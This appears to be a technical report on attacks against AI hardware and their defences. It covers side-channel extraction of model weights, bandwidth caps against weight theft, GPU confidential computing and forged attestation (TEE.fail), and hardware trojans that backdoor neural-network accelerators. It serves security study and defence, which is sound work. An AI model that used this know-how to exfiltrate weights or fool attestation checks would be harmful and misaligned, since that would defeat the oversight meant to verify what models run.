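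In *HyperTheft*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network to turn the pattern of repeats into weights for a new model that does the same job as the original. On image tasks with two categories, the substitutes were 77% to 97% accurate, compared with 90% to 98% for the originals. The team did not need to know the original's structure or query it. But the substitutes had different weights from the originals, and all the tasks were small, with at most ten categories. The team simulated the recording step for most of the models because the recording tool did not yet work with AMD's latest firmware. For the larger vision models, the team recovered only the layers inside the protected environment and assumed the rest were public.

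Yuan and colleagues note that Intel's newer design returns zeros when outside software reads encrypted memory, though someone physically tapping the memory could still see the repeats. They also suggest adding tiny random changes to a model's intermediate results so that values repeat less often. A 2026 successor, *DNN Latency Sequencing*, targets models inside Intel's SGX environments and recovers their structure but not their weights. Both experiments concern main processors, so they provide little evidence about models that run on accelerators.

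### Electromagnetic signals

The current in a chip varies with the numbers it is processing, and the changing current gives off weak radio waves. Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023), in *BarraCUDA*, used these signals to recover individual weights from a GPU. They worked on two NVIDIA Jetson boards, small computers made for cameras, drones and similar products. The attacker must already know the model's structure and be able to open the device.

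The team recovered 9,564 values from the first two layers of an image classifier on one board and 316 from the first layer on the other. The whole classifier has millions of values. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a survey, reports that the measurements took around 15 million recordings over 10 days. After that, each weight took five or six minutes of computing. Horvath and colleagues write that they lacked the resources to extract the full model, but that a well-funded company or state would have them. They add that larger GPUs would probably require more probes and money.

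*Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, comes closer to current practice. The researchers extracted weights from Tensor Cores, the circuits that do most of the arithmetic in language models. However, they did this on a Jetson board running a network of only two layers. They also detected signals from an RTX 4090 desktop card running a language model, from a metre away and through glass. They describe that part as exploratory, and detecting a signal is far easier than reading billions of weights from it.

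In *TPUXtract*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) targeted Google's Edge TPU, which shares a name with Google's data-centre accelerators but draws only about two watts. They recovered the settings of each layer in several well-known image models with 99.91% accuracy. Their university, NC State, described this in a press release as recreating a stolen model with 99.91% accuracy, which is misleading because the attack recovered no weights. The university added that countermeasures were the next step.

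Other recent work has targeted users' data instead of the models. In *Leaking at the Edge*, Pankner, Gnad and colleagues recovered inputs from the same Google chip. In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026) measured a Raspberry Pi 5, a hobbyist computer, while it ran a public language model with a billion weights. They could tell, 97.2% of the time, which of 50 sensitive words the model had produced.

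Shielding and added electrical noise weaken all such signals. Developers can also shuffle the order of multiplications, which makes individual weights harder to isolate. After BarraCUDA, NVIDIA advised keeping attackers away from the device, which is easier for a chip in a guarded data centre than for one in a street camera.

| Attack | Hardware and model | Access | Weights recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
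| Hermes, Zhu and colleagues | Consumer graphics cards; up to 15 million weights | Physical | All |
| LeftoverLocals, Sorensen and Khlaaf | AMD desktop card; 7 billion weights | Ordinary user | None in full; recovered answers |
| NVBleed, Zhang and colleagues | P100 and V100; 18 applications | Ordinary user | None |
| PAGE404, Nazaraliyev and colleagues | GH200; several language models | Ordinary user | None |
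| HyperTheft, Yuan and colleagues | AMD processors, partly simulated; small classifiers | Administrator | Working substitutes |
| BarraCUDA, Horvath and colleagues | Jetson boards; millions of weights | Physical | Up to 9,564 values |
| TPUXtract, Kurian and colleagues | Edge TPU; image models | Physical | None; recovered structure |

Hermes and HyperTheft produced working copies only of small models. BarraCUDA, TPUXtract and Kraken's extraction of weights worked only on embedded chips.

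### Why size matters

A simple formula shows how far most of these results are from the theft of a frontier model:

time = size of weights ÷ rate of leak

A trillion one-byte weights take up a terabyte. Moving that much data takes about 11.6 days at one megabyte per second, or a little over three years at ten kilobytes per second.

NVBleed's covert channel would take about 3.6 years to send the same terabyte, and PAGE404's about 30 years. At BarraCUDA's best speed of five minutes per weight, one computer would take about 9.5 million years to extract a trillion weights. Even 10,000 computers sharing the work would take about 950 years. Better methods will shorten these times, and *Kraken* already improves on BarraCUDA's efficiency, but the gap is too large for ordinary improvements to close.

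### Limits on outbound bandwidth

A laboratory can slow the theft of a model by limiting how fast data leaves the building. Anthropic announced in May 2025, alongside its Claude Opus 4 model, that it had begun limiting outbound traffic from the systems that hold its weights.

The physical cap in the SL5 draft goes further, because an intruder who has taken over the software on the machines that hold the weights cannot raise it. It also works even if nobody notices the theft. Thiergart and colleagues don't specify a number, which would depend on the model's size and the expected attacker. Their main assumption is that the model is much larger than the outputs that need to leave. If it isn't, the laboratory needs other controls.

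That assumption fits the draft's main case, a laboratory using a model for its own research, better than it fits a laboratory serving the public. If a service sends out a million tokens a second, at about four bytes each, its ordinary traffic is four megabytes per second, enough to carry a terabyte in under three days. The draft suggests sending out less, for example by removing a model's reasoning text from its answers before they cross the boundary.

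The cap also makes it harder to train one model across several sites, because any transfer above the limit has to travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues accept that this may make such training infeasible.

Compression weakens the protection. Storing each weight in four bits instead of eight halves the time needed to steal them, and a thief may accept a somewhat worse copy to get a smaller file. If someone could shrink the model tenfold, three years at ten kilobytes per second would become about four months. A laboratory should therefore base its cap on the smallest version worth stealing. That version can be very small if the secret is only an adjustment to a public model. *Kraken* points out that a common method of fine-tuning changes only a small subset of the weights, so a thief needs only those. At ten kilobytes per second, a thief could copy a 100-megabyte adjustment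 in under three hours.

A thief willing to copy a model slowly is a smaller but real threat. RAND warns that most advanced intrusions last for years, so a three-year transfer could finish before anyone discovers it. But the thief would then have a three-year-old model, which is worth much less than a new one. A slow transfer also gives the laboratory more time to notice if someone is watching the traffic, so the draft asks for monitoring as well as the cap.

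The hardest objection to answer is that weights can leave by routes other than the capped connection. An employee can carry out a terabyte on a pocket-sized drive. Radio signals from a chip bypass the connection too, so the draft also calls for shielded racks. And a rival can train its own model on the answers that the laboratory deliberately sends out, without taking any weights.

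## Confidential computing and attestation: what they prove and where they have failed

Chip makers designed confidential computing to protect against people who tap a server's PCIe link and administrators who read a GPU's memory. Attestation gives an outsider signed evidence that these protections are on. An AI laboratory could use both to keep model weights from the people who run its servers, and an auditor could use attestation to check a claim about what those servers loaded.

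NVIDIA's design for confidential computing on GPUs also needs a main processor with its own trusted execution environment, either Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP. The processor runs the customer's software in a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the host's operating system and administrator cannot read. The virtual machine holds the code and weights before they go to the GPU, and it has full rights to configure the GPU. Gu and colleagues conclude that anyone who breaks into the virtual machine also defeats the GPU's protections.

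### From a fused key to the release of the weights

Attestation relies on pairs of keys. The device signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular device or organisation. On an H100, the process runs as follows:

1. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique private key into the chip's fuses. Only a security processor inside the GPU can use it. NVIDIA keeps the public key and issues a certificate for it.
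2. When the GPU starts, it checks and measures its firmware. It mixes its fused secret with some of those measurements to derive a second pair of keys, the attestation key, so different firmware would produce a different key. The first key signs a certificate for the second.
3. The verifier, which is the program that checks the evidence, collects a chain of five certificates leading from the attestation key to NVIDIA's root certificate. It uses its own copy of the root certificate, because a compromised driver could supply a false one. It also asks an NVIDIA service whether any certificate in the chain has lost its validity.
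4. The GPU sends a report signed with the attestation key. The report holds 64 records, each with the digest of a piece of firmware or a setting, and it names the firmware and driver versions.
5. The verifier downloads NVIDIA's reference values for those versions, checks NVIDIA's signature on them and compares them with the report. A single mismatch means that the GPU is not in the expected state.
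6. If the GPU's report and a similar report from the main processor both pass, a key service releases the key that decrypts the model weights.

Most of attestation's practical effect comes from the last step, because a machine that fails never receives a usable model. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* divides the work between several parties. The model's owner decides which measurements are acceptable, a separate authority holds the keys, and the company that runs the servers gets neither the keys nor the unencrypted weights. A laboratory that runs its own model on its own servers may fill all these roles. An outside overseer would then have to rely on the attestation reports alone, unless the overseer or another independent party ran the key service.

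NVIDIA offers an online service as the main way to check attestation reports, and a local verifier for sites cut off from the internet. It warns that a local verifier may use out-of-date information about revoked certificates. A laboratory that isolates its most valuable servers therefore has to find another way to bring in up-to-date revocation data.

### What a passing report leaves open

A passing report shows that NVIDIA made the chip, that the chip loaded approved firmware in an approved configuration, and that its certificates were still valid when the verifier checked. The main processor's report adds a measurement of the software that the confidential virtual machine loaded at launch.

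Neither report covers what happens after launch. The launch measurements cover firmware, settings and launch software, not the running model. They would still match if an intruder used a flaw in the program that runs the model to take over that program ten minutes after launch, or if someone changed a weight in memory, as in the Rowhammer experiments. Checking the weights during operation requires other methods.

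Repeating attestation helps only a little. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* describes attestation as typically a one-time event at startup, while in the release notes for its confidential computing software, NVIDIA (2025) recommends regular attestations. A second check could reveal that a GPU had restarted with different firmware or that NVIDIA had revoked a certificate since the first check, but it would provide little evidence of whether someone had taken over a program in that time.

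NVIDIA says its design also does not protect against a malicious software image from the model's provider, vulnerable code inside the virtual machine, an application that logs its users' data, or a dishonest administrator of the key service. If the reference value belongs to a flawed or malicious program, that program will always pass attestation.

A GPU can also fail attestation when nobody has tampered with it. On some Hopper GPUs, NVIDIA permanently disables faulty memory channels so that the chip can stay in use. This repair changes the measurements, and NVIDIA warned that attestation could then fail with certain driver versions. Such false alarms could lead inspectors to accuse innocent owners or, once they are used to harmless failures, to overlook real tampering.

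Confidential computing can remove evidence an auditor would want. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, explain that the full protected mode turns off performance counters, because an attacker could use them to infer what the GPU is doing. It also limits the baseboard management controller to basic information about the card's health. Both changes protect the customer from the machine's operator. But an auditor checking whether a GPU was used for training or for answering questions would want the same readings, and would have to get them from software inside the protected environment. A developer mode leaves the counters on, but a GPU in that mode fails attestation.

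Attestation depends entirely on digital signatures. The H100's identity key uses a common type, ECC-384. Anyone who could forge such signatures could produce false reports that a verifier would accept, and NVIDIA could not replace the fused key in chips it had already sold.

### What Hopper and Blackwell encrypt

NVIDIA introduced GPU confidential computing with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and extended it in Blackwell, which includes the B200. The two versions differ mainly in the links between GPUs.

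| Where the data is | Hopper (H100) | Blackwell (B200) |
|---|---|---|
| PCIe, between processor and GPU | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| NVLink, between GPUs | Not encrypted | Encrypted |
| The accelerator's own memory | Not encrypted | Probably not encrypted |

On PCIe, both generations normally pass data through a staging area in ordinary memory that both the virtual machine and the GPU can reach. The sender encrypts the data first, and the receiver decrypts it after copying it out. Blackwell can also encrypt the link directly, which avoids the extra copying but requires a compatible processor and software. According to Gu and colleagues, NVIDIA's driver version 590 still supported only the staging method on both generations, and Linux first supported encrypting the link in February 2026.

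A customer who needs several Hopper GPUs can put all eight in a server inside one confidential virtual machine, but traffic between the GPUs then crosses NVLink unencrypted. A reply on NVIDIA's developer forum, in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, confirms that a physical attack could expose this data. It adds that NVLink is proprietary, so equipment that can decode it may be hard to get. That would deter a hobbyist more than a state. Blackwell closes the gap with encryption circuits that work at or near the link's full speed, according to another forum reply, in *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*

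Sources differ on whether Blackwell encrypts the accelerator's memory. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* states in its introduction that weights stay encrypted in GPU memory, but its list of what the B200 encrypts includes only the links and the command channel. NVIDIA's documents suggest that the B200's memory is not encrypted. NVIDIA states that the H100's high-bandwidth memory "is not encrypted" because it sits in the same package as the chip and everyday tools cannot reach it. NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes mention memory encryption for one Blackwell product, the RTX PRO 6000, whose memory is outside the package. The B200 entry in the same notes does not mention it. Nertney and Mandakolathur also write that data is decrypted once it reaches the protected region of a Hopper or Blackwell GPU.

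The B200 therefore probably keeps weights unencrypted in its high-bandwidth memory, as the H100 does, and relies on the chip package to prevent physical access. A hardware firewall still blocks host software from the protected region. The lack of encryption matters only against someone who can open the package and probe the memory without destroying it, which Gu and colleagues consider difficult and likely to ruin the chip.

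NVIDIA's next platform, Vera Rubin NVL72, extends the protected domain from a server to a rack. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes a single domain of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs.

### What the protection costs

Confidential computing now only slightly slows a trained model that is answering users' questions. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* compared the same B200 server with the feature on and off in June 2026. Well-configured models lost about 1% to 3% of their speed. Poorly configured ones lost 30% to 40%, which may explain why the feature has a reputation for being slow.

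Almost all of the slowdown comes from communication. The GPU's arithmetic runs at full speed, but the processor takes about 15.7 microseconds to submit each piece of work to the GPU, compared with 3.5 without protection. The delay adds up when software sends many small pieces. In a synthetic test that imitated a language model, protection made each step take 2.41 times as long when the processor submitted every operation separately, but only 1.04 times as long when the software bundled a whole step into one submission.

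In NVIDIA's tests of the newer B300 with a 397-billion-parameter model, throughput fell by 1.0% to 7.5%. The company advertises 98% of normal performance, but the loss exceeded 2% in 12 of the 14 settings it tested.

Protected mode slows training more, because GPUs spend much of a training run exchanging results, and Blackwell encrypts that traffic. In the June 2026 benchmark, training on eight GPUs in one server was 10% to 13% slower, so a 100-day run would take roughly 10 to 15 days longer. NVIDIA reported in 2025 that a fault in one version of its communication library could slow multi-GPU work in protected mode on Hopper by up to 10%, and recommended a corrected version.

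None of these figures covers a frontier training run, which uses thousands of servers. Such a run normally relies on a direct route between network cards and GPUs, which NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes list as incompatible with confidential computing. The 2026 benchmark did not measure traffic between servers, which it describes as structurally harder to protect. A laboratory could already serve a model under confidential computing with little overhead, but the public measurements don't show that it could train a frontier model that way.

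### What remains visible to the host

Gu and colleagues, from IBM Research and Ohio State University, published the most detailed independent study of NVIDIA's design. They acted as a hostile administrator and looked for anything the host could still see or change on an H100 in protected mode.

The firewall mostly worked as NVIDIA promised. About 8% of the roughly 4.2 million locations in the GPU's control space returned a value to the host in ordinary mode, but only 1,042 did in protected mode. Gu and colleagues ask NVIDIA to explain what those locations do and why the host needs them.

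They then followed data along six routes between the virtual machine and the GPU. The commands were encrypted or signed, but some of the bookkeeping data around them was not. The host could see when certain commands were waiting and in what order. It could also change some of the bookkeeping data, which might make the GPU reorder, repeat or skip commands. For large transfers on one route, the time taken revealed roughly how much data had moved. The signals that report when the GPU has finished erasing old data were also unprotected.

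These are real weaknesses, since a design meant to preserve integrity should not let the host reorder work. But Gu and colleagues did not recover any weights or make a model give a wrong answer, and in several places signatures would probably stop an attacker from going further. They tested only one GPU at a time, and they could not assess the sixth route, which carries users' data and programs, because NVIDIA keeps the relevant software closed. They reported their findings to NVIDIA, and in a conference talk they called the design "a major step forward" that secures bulk data, though not always its context.

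### Four attacks on the processor's memory

The most damaging attacks have targeted not the GPU but the main processor, which attests to the environment the GPU runs in. Processors encrypt a confidential virtual machine's memory because someone with physical access to the machine can reach the memory modules plugged into its board.

BadRAM (2024) used memory aliasing, in which two addresses lead to the same place in memory. Gu and colleagues cite it among the flaws researchers have found in AMD's SEV-SNP, and note that such flaws call for prompt firmware updates.

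Two attacks, Battering RAM and WireTap, followed in the autumn of 2025. Both used an interposer, a device that sits between the processor and a memory module. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) describes them as attacks on SGX, an older Intel environment that protects single programs, and as specific to Intel's third-generation Xeon processors, which use DDR4 memory. Newer servers with DDR5 memory might still have been safe.

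That hope ended a few weeks later, in October 2025, when Chuang, Seto and colleagues reported in *TEE.fail* the first attack of this kind on DDR5. It worked against current processors from both Intel and AMD. The team spent less than $1,000 on equipment, buying parts second-hand, whereas earlier research had put the cost at around $170,000.

On Intel machines, the team extracted the key that the processor uses to prove it is genuine. The machines were fully updated, and Intel's system rated them as trusted. The key let the team sign false attestation reports for any computer, including one with no protection. According to a post on an Ethereum research forum, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, one forged report contained nonsensical measurements and still passed at Intel's highest trust level.

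The same keys, which came from the processor rather than a GPU, also undermined NVIDIA's attestation. Chuang and colleagues presented a genuine GPU report from a different computer as their own, along with a forged Intel report that made the surrounding machine look protected. Two applications they ran this way, one of them a front end for a language model, passed NVIDIA's attestation without any of the protections that the reports described. A key service that accepted such evidence would send the key for a model's weights to a machine whose owner could read the weights.

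After earlier attacks, AMD changed its newest server processors to stop other software from reading encrypted memory. Researchers instead read the encrypted data from the memory bus and recovered signing keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine.

These results required physical access, as SecurityWeek and others reported. Schneier (2025) adds in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that the attacker must also control the host's operating system. A remote intruder cannot meet the first condition, but the machine's owner meets both without breaking any rules. The work takes three minutes according to Schneier and about 15 according to the forum post.

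### Why encrypted memory gave the keys away

The 2025 attacks exploit the same weakness that HyperTheft had exploited on AMD processors. The memory encryption is deterministic, so a value that repeats at the same address produces the same ciphertext each time.

Suppose a program stores either "yes" or "no" at some address. An observer who cannot decrypt it will still see only two patterns there, and after working out which one means "yes", can read that address as if it were unencrypted. Intel describes the result as a dictionary that translates encrypted values into readable ones, and notes that it works on data with little variety. A long secret key has a great deal of variety as a whole, but software that signs with it handles it in small pieces, which each have little.

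The usual remedy is to mix in a number that changes every time, so that a repeated value looks different. NVIDIA does this on PCIe. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that without a changing number, the same message would look identical each time, which they call unacceptable because of what an attacker could learn. This protected data on its way to the GPU from the weakness that exposed it in the processor's memory.

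Intel had avoided this problem in an earlier version of SGX for personal computers, which used stronger encryption but protected at most 512 megabytes. Server customers wanted up to a terabyte, about 2,000 times as much, and the stronger encryption requires the processor to store and look up a changing number for every small block of memory. According to Chuang and colleagues, the move to servers also removed checks that would have detected altered or replayed data. They expect such attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future, because Intel has indicated that it cannot correct the encryption in existing processors with an update.

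### Physical attacks and the owner of the machine

Intel responded to TEE.fail by saying that its products still do not protect against physical attacks of this type. AMD takes the same position and plans no firmware updates, according to the Ethereum forum post.

NVIDIA's documents are inconsistent about whether confidential computing protects against physical attacks. Its early article on the H100 lists them among the threats covered. Nertney and Mandakolathur include "basic physical attacks" but exclude sophisticated ones. They set the goal that devices placed on the PCIe link or on DDR memory should not be able to leak data or code, and TEE.fail used a device on DDR memory. The undated *Trust & Threat Model* tells customers that the design does not protect against physical attack. Part of the explanation may be that NVIDIA leaves encryption of the host's memory to Intel and AMD, so only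 they could meet the goal it had set, and both exclude such attacks.

There is a reasonable case for excluding physical attacks. Most customers of confidential computing rent machines from a large cloud company and worry about hackers, other tenants or a rogue administrator working remotely. All of these attack through software, and the kind of encryption Intel and AMD use still makes such attacks much harder. The cloud company guards its buildings, and it would lose its business if customers learned that it was tapping their memory. Protecting every memory module against physical tampering would make servers slower and more expensive for everyone, to counter a threat few customers face.

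Schneier disagrees because physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". He is right about how people have used the technology, but not about what Intel and AMD promised. Chuang and colleagues found blockchain networks that let anyone with a passing attestation report join from any location, and gave secrets to the machines that joined. Those networks used the technology so that they wouldn't have to trust the owner of the building where a machine was kept, but the technology assumes that nobody in the building will tamper with the machine.

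Oversight of AI would repeat that mistake if it relied on attestation alone. Suppose a government wants proof that a laboratory ran only approved software on its accelerators. The laboratory owns the servers, employs the technicians and can open a server case at any time. Advising Intel and AMD's customers to choose a cloud they trust does not help the government, because it is trying to establish whether it can trust the operator. Any company that can afford a single AI server could also afford the equipment for an attack.

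Guarding most of the machines would not be enough either, because a key from one unguarded processor can sign reports for any number of others, and nobody can revoke it until someone discovers that it has leaked. Chuang and colleagues describe a better approach, which some of the blockchain networks have begun to adopt. The verifier keeps a list of individual processors known to be in secure places and rejects reports signed with any other processor's key.

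An overseer could draw up such a list for a laboratory's servers, but would then need inspectors, seals or cameras to make sure nobody opens the listed machines. A laboratory that only wants to protect its own weights has an easier task, because it already guards the building and has no reason to tamper with its own servers. Its remaining physical risk is a technician or visitor who gets a few minutes alone at a rack.

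## Malicious circuits added during chip design or manufacture

Every check in confidential computing relies on a chip made by NVIDIA, Intel or AMD, and none of the checks examines that chip's circuits. A hardware trojan is a malicious change made to those circuits during design or manufacture. It might make the chip leak a key, give a wrong result or stop working. It usually has a trigger, which is a condition that sets it off, such as a rare input, but some trojans act all the time.

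Checking the firmware's signature would not reveal a trojan, because the altered chip would run the maker's genuine code, and the signature would still match. The chip would also pass attestation, since it would hold a properly certified key and sign a report in which every value was correct. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) states that attestation alone cannot guarantee the absence of backdoors.

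The industry accepts this limit. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) excludes from its scope attacks at the time of chip manufacture or key generation, though it covers cruder changes such as an added debugging port. The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, notes that the technology assumes an honest manufacturer and supply chain, even when the attacker is a state.

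### Who could alter what

Most chip companies do not own a factory. NVIDIA, for example, designs its accelerators, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them. Designers also license circuit blocks from other firms and rely on design software from specialist suppliers. *Ten years of hardware Trojans*, a survey, treats the factory, the licensed blocks and the design software as possible sources of malicious circuits.

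| Stage | Who could act | What they could alter |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The chip company's engineers, or whoever controls their design software | The circuit description itself |
| Licensed blocks | The outside vendor | The inside of a block that the buyer may be unable to inspect |
| Foundry | A foundry employee, the foundry itself, or someone who intercepts the files on the way | The layout, the masks that print it, or the treatment of the silicon |
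| Testing | Test staff | No circuits, but they could let altered chips through |
| Packaging and shipping | Assemblers and carriers | They could swap a finished chip for an altered copy |
| Board assembly | The server's manufacturer and its suppliers | Components and wiring around the chip |

*Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, a NIST paper by Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues (2025), uses a ten-point scale to rate the threat from people who collude to tamper with a chip. A conspiracy of the designer, the integrator (who combines the circuit blocks) and the manufacturer scores 10. The score drops to 8 without the manufacturer and to 6 without the designer. Designers are the most dangerous because they know the circuit well enough to choose a trigger that testers will almost never hit. A manufacturer has to fit extra hardware into a finished layout, where it is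 easier to find.

The scale ranks risks without measuring them, and the last part of the reasoning is open to doubt. Researchers have shown two kinds of foundry change that add no hardware.

### From altered processors to altered accelerators

Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues demonstrated the first kind in *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (2013). They showed that a foundry could sabotage a circuit by changing only its dopants, the impurities that determine how each part of a transistor conducts electricity. The circuit's wires and visible shapes would stay the same. The team applied this to the design of Intel's random-number generator, whose output is used to make secret keys. The altered version's output depended on as few as 32 random bits, so a computer could try all of the roughly 4.3 billion possibilities. The output still passed NIST's statistical tests for randomness.

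Becker and colleagues worked on designs and did not report making a chip. They thought an attacker's main practical obstacle would be learning enough about a secret design and its test procedure. Their trojan does not directly affect an AI model, but it lets an attacker guess encryption keys, which would undermine any encryption that uses those keys to protect the weights.

For *A2* (2016), Yang and colleagues at the University of Michigan had a processor manufactured with a trojan inside. The trojan was a tiny analogue circuit that a foundry could add to a finished layout, and it let an ordinary program take full control of the processor. This experiment did not involve an AI model either, but it prompted work on defences, including *T-TER* (2019), which proposes routing a chip's wires so that such tampering becomes evident.

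In *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks*, Clements and Lao (2018) were among the first to propose hardware trojans aimed at the models themselves, which they tested in simulation on small image classifiers. Many later proposals assumed that the attacker knew, when the chip was made, which model it would run. Attackers rarely know this about an accelerator, because its buyers will run models that haven't been trained yet.

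In *Evil from Within* (2023), Warnecke, Speith and colleagues dealt with this problem by making the trojan programmable. It does nothing until someone loads it with replacement weights for a particular model. The team added it to a commercial accelerator design from Xilinx, which they ran on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the owner can reconfigure, rather than manufacturing a chip. Replacing 30 weights in a model that recognises traffic signs made it classify stop signs carrying a chosen pattern as right-of-way signs 78% of the time. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed at about 94%, the same as for the untouched model on that hardware, and the accelerator ran no slower.

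Because the substitution happens inside the accelerator, the weights in storage and main memory remain correct and any check of them passes. But the attacker needs access during design or manufacture and again once the chip is in use, when they must copy the model, work out the replacement weights and load them. Warnecke and colleagues argue that the attack would also work on chips with a similar architecture, such as Google's TPU, though they did not test this.

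Two recent projects change what an attacker needs to know or have access to. *HAMLOCK* (2025) splits a backdoor between the model and the chip, so the attacker has to tamper with both. The model gives the wrong answer only on altered hardware, so a developer who tested it on unaltered hardware would not see the backdoor work. *FINN-Tro* (2026) concerns FINN, a software tool that turns a trained model into a circuit built to run it. Because the model exists before the hardware, the attacker does not have to design the malicious circuit without knowing the model. The malicious logic went unnoticed through the whole design process. On a small FPGA board, it reduced the model's accuracy but left its speed close to normal.

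All the accelerator experiments used models that were already trained, so they provide no evidence that a trojan could steer a training run. None of the experiments used a data-centre GPU or a large language model.

### Comparing a chip with its design

The most direct way to look for a foundry's changes is to photograph the chip and compare the picture with the design. In the 2023 paper *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested this on four real chips from successive manufacturing generations, labelled from 90 down to 28 nanometres, with smaller numbers meaning smaller features. One team made ten changes per chip, and the other tried to find them without knowing where they were.

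The first team could not alter the chips, which had already been made, so it altered the design files instead, which produces the same kind of mismatch. It changed standard cells, the small ready-made groups of transistors that each perform one logical operation. In each design, four changes imitated adding a cell where the original had only filler, and six imitated replacing one working cell with another.

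| Generation | Changes found | False alarms | Cells on the chip | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 10 of 10 | 136 | 453,850 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 10 of 10 | 6 | 571,060 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 10 of 10 | 15 | 917,819 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 7 of 10 | 360 | 1,467,851 | 36 hours |

The searchers found 37 of the 40 changes. The three they missed were all replaced cells on the 28-nanometre chip. The search also produced 517 false alarms among 3.4 million cells, few enough for a person to check each one by eye.

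The team needed a milling machine and chemical etching to remove silicon from the back of the chip, and a scanning electron microscope to take several thousand pictures. Dirt was a recurring problem because one speck of dust or a hair can hide a whole row of cells on the smallest chip, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*. The team expected better results with a clean room and a microscope made for imaging chips.

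Better equipment will solve only part of the problem. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) re-analysed the same pictures with an improved method and found all 40 changes. But they also found pairs of cells that do opposite things and look the same, or nearly the same, in the images. Swapping one cell in a pair for the other is the second kind of foundry change that adds no hardware. The 28-nanometre generation had the most such pairs, with five that their method could not tell apart at all. In a processor design that they did not manufacture, swapping two or three cells was enough to remove the barrier between ordinary programs and the operating system.

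Dorschel and colleagues expect still smaller generations to be worse. This is a reasonable guess, not an established trend, because they had only one 28-nanometre chip to go on. It matters because current accelerators have much smaller features than any chip in the study. The remedy they tested was to avoid the look-alike cells, which made the 28-nanometre design only 0.013% larger and increased its power use by only 0.022%. Special imaging can also reveal differences in dopants, including some of those that Becker and colleagues relied on, but doing this evenly across a whole chip would be expensive.

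AI chips are also harder to inspect because of their size. The imaged area of the 28-nanometre chip was just under one square millimetre. NVIDIA's H100 measures 814 square millimetres, so one microscope working at the same rate would need about three and a half years to photograph it. Several faster microscopes could shorten this enough that a government might pay for it, although the H100's smaller features would also require sharper images.

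### Checks that leave the chip intact

Ordinary factory tests look for defects, and a trojan with a rare trigger will usually pass them. Testers can also measure a chip's power use or timing and compare it with that of a chip known to be clean. In 2026, Baltagi, Nasser and Baghdadi published a version of this method for AI accelerators that applies machine learning to power readings. *An Enhanced Adaptive Graph Neural Network (AGNN) for Hardware Trojan Identification* (2026) cites it among many learning-based methods. In 2013, Becker and colleagues raised the problem of where to get the clean chip, since every copy has the trojan if it was already in the design.

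The same objection applies to imaging, because a perfect match between a chip and its design file shows only that the foundry added nothing. A malicious circuit could still have come from the designer, a licensed block or the design software, and finding it requires inspecting the design itself. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (2026) surveys the use of language models for this and includes an AI accelerator as a case study. An outside overseer could inspect the design only if the chip company handed over its most valuable secrets.

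Designers can also make it harder for a foundry to add malicious circuits by leaving little room for them. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* describes a contest in which 23 chip designers, in four teams, tried to secure layouts for a 7-nanometre process against three attackers. Even the best layouts had some exploitable weaknesses.

Warnecke and colleagues suggest comparing many of an accelerator's outputs with those of the same model run in software on other hardware. This can expose a discrepancy regardless of who caused it, but only if the test inputs include the trigger. They also note that shuffling the order in which weights reach the accelerator would stop their own trojan from finding its targets, but the malicious circuit would remain.

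### Why sampling says little about one shipment

Imaging destroys the chip, so inspectors can examine only a sample and must infer the state of the rest. X-ray methods that leave the chip intact currently need a particle accelerator or produce images that are too coarse.

The inference is sound if the attacker altered the masks from which the foundry prints every chip. All the chips then have the same trojan, and one is enough to find it, provided the images can show it. It is much weaker if only some chips are affected. If a fraction *p* of the chips is altered and inspectors destroy *n* of them at random, then:

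chance of missing the trojan = (1 − p)ⁿ

If a laboratory received 10,000 accelerators and 100 of them were altered, inspectors who destroyed and photographed ten would miss the trojan about 90% of the time. They would have to examine about 300 this way for a 95% chance of finding it. No sample size helps if the attacker swaps the chips after the inspectors have taken their sample, or sends altered chips to one customer while the inspectors test another's.

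Targeting a specific buyer also has drawbacks for the attacker. A small altered batch needs its own masks, which cost millions of dollars for an advanced chip, and someone has to get that batch to the buyer unnoticed.

### How much of a threat this is

Hardware trojans are feasible, since Yang and colleagues built one. Dorschel and colleagues point out that a single employee with access to the layout files could make a small change by swapping cells. Warnecke and colleagues consider their own attack within reach of states and multinational companies.

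An attacker's reason for choosing this method to change a particular model is much less clear. The attacker must start work years before that model exists, and later still needs access to the machine and a copy of the weights. Someone with that access can often alter the model through software, as Eclypsium did. The trojan's main advantages would then be that checks of the stored weights still pass and that reinstalling every program does not remove it.

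This argument about timing is weaker for stolen weights and false records, because an attacker could target random-number generators, secret keys and the barriers between programs without knowing anything about future AI. These do much the same job in each generation of chips, whatever model is running. A laboratory should therefore worry more about a trojan that weakens its security in general than about one that gives its next model an opinion chosen by the attacker.

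Even then, a state would probably try firmware flaws and stolen passwords first. They are quicker and cheaper, and the intruder can erase the traces, whereas a trojan leaves permanent evidence in every altered chip.

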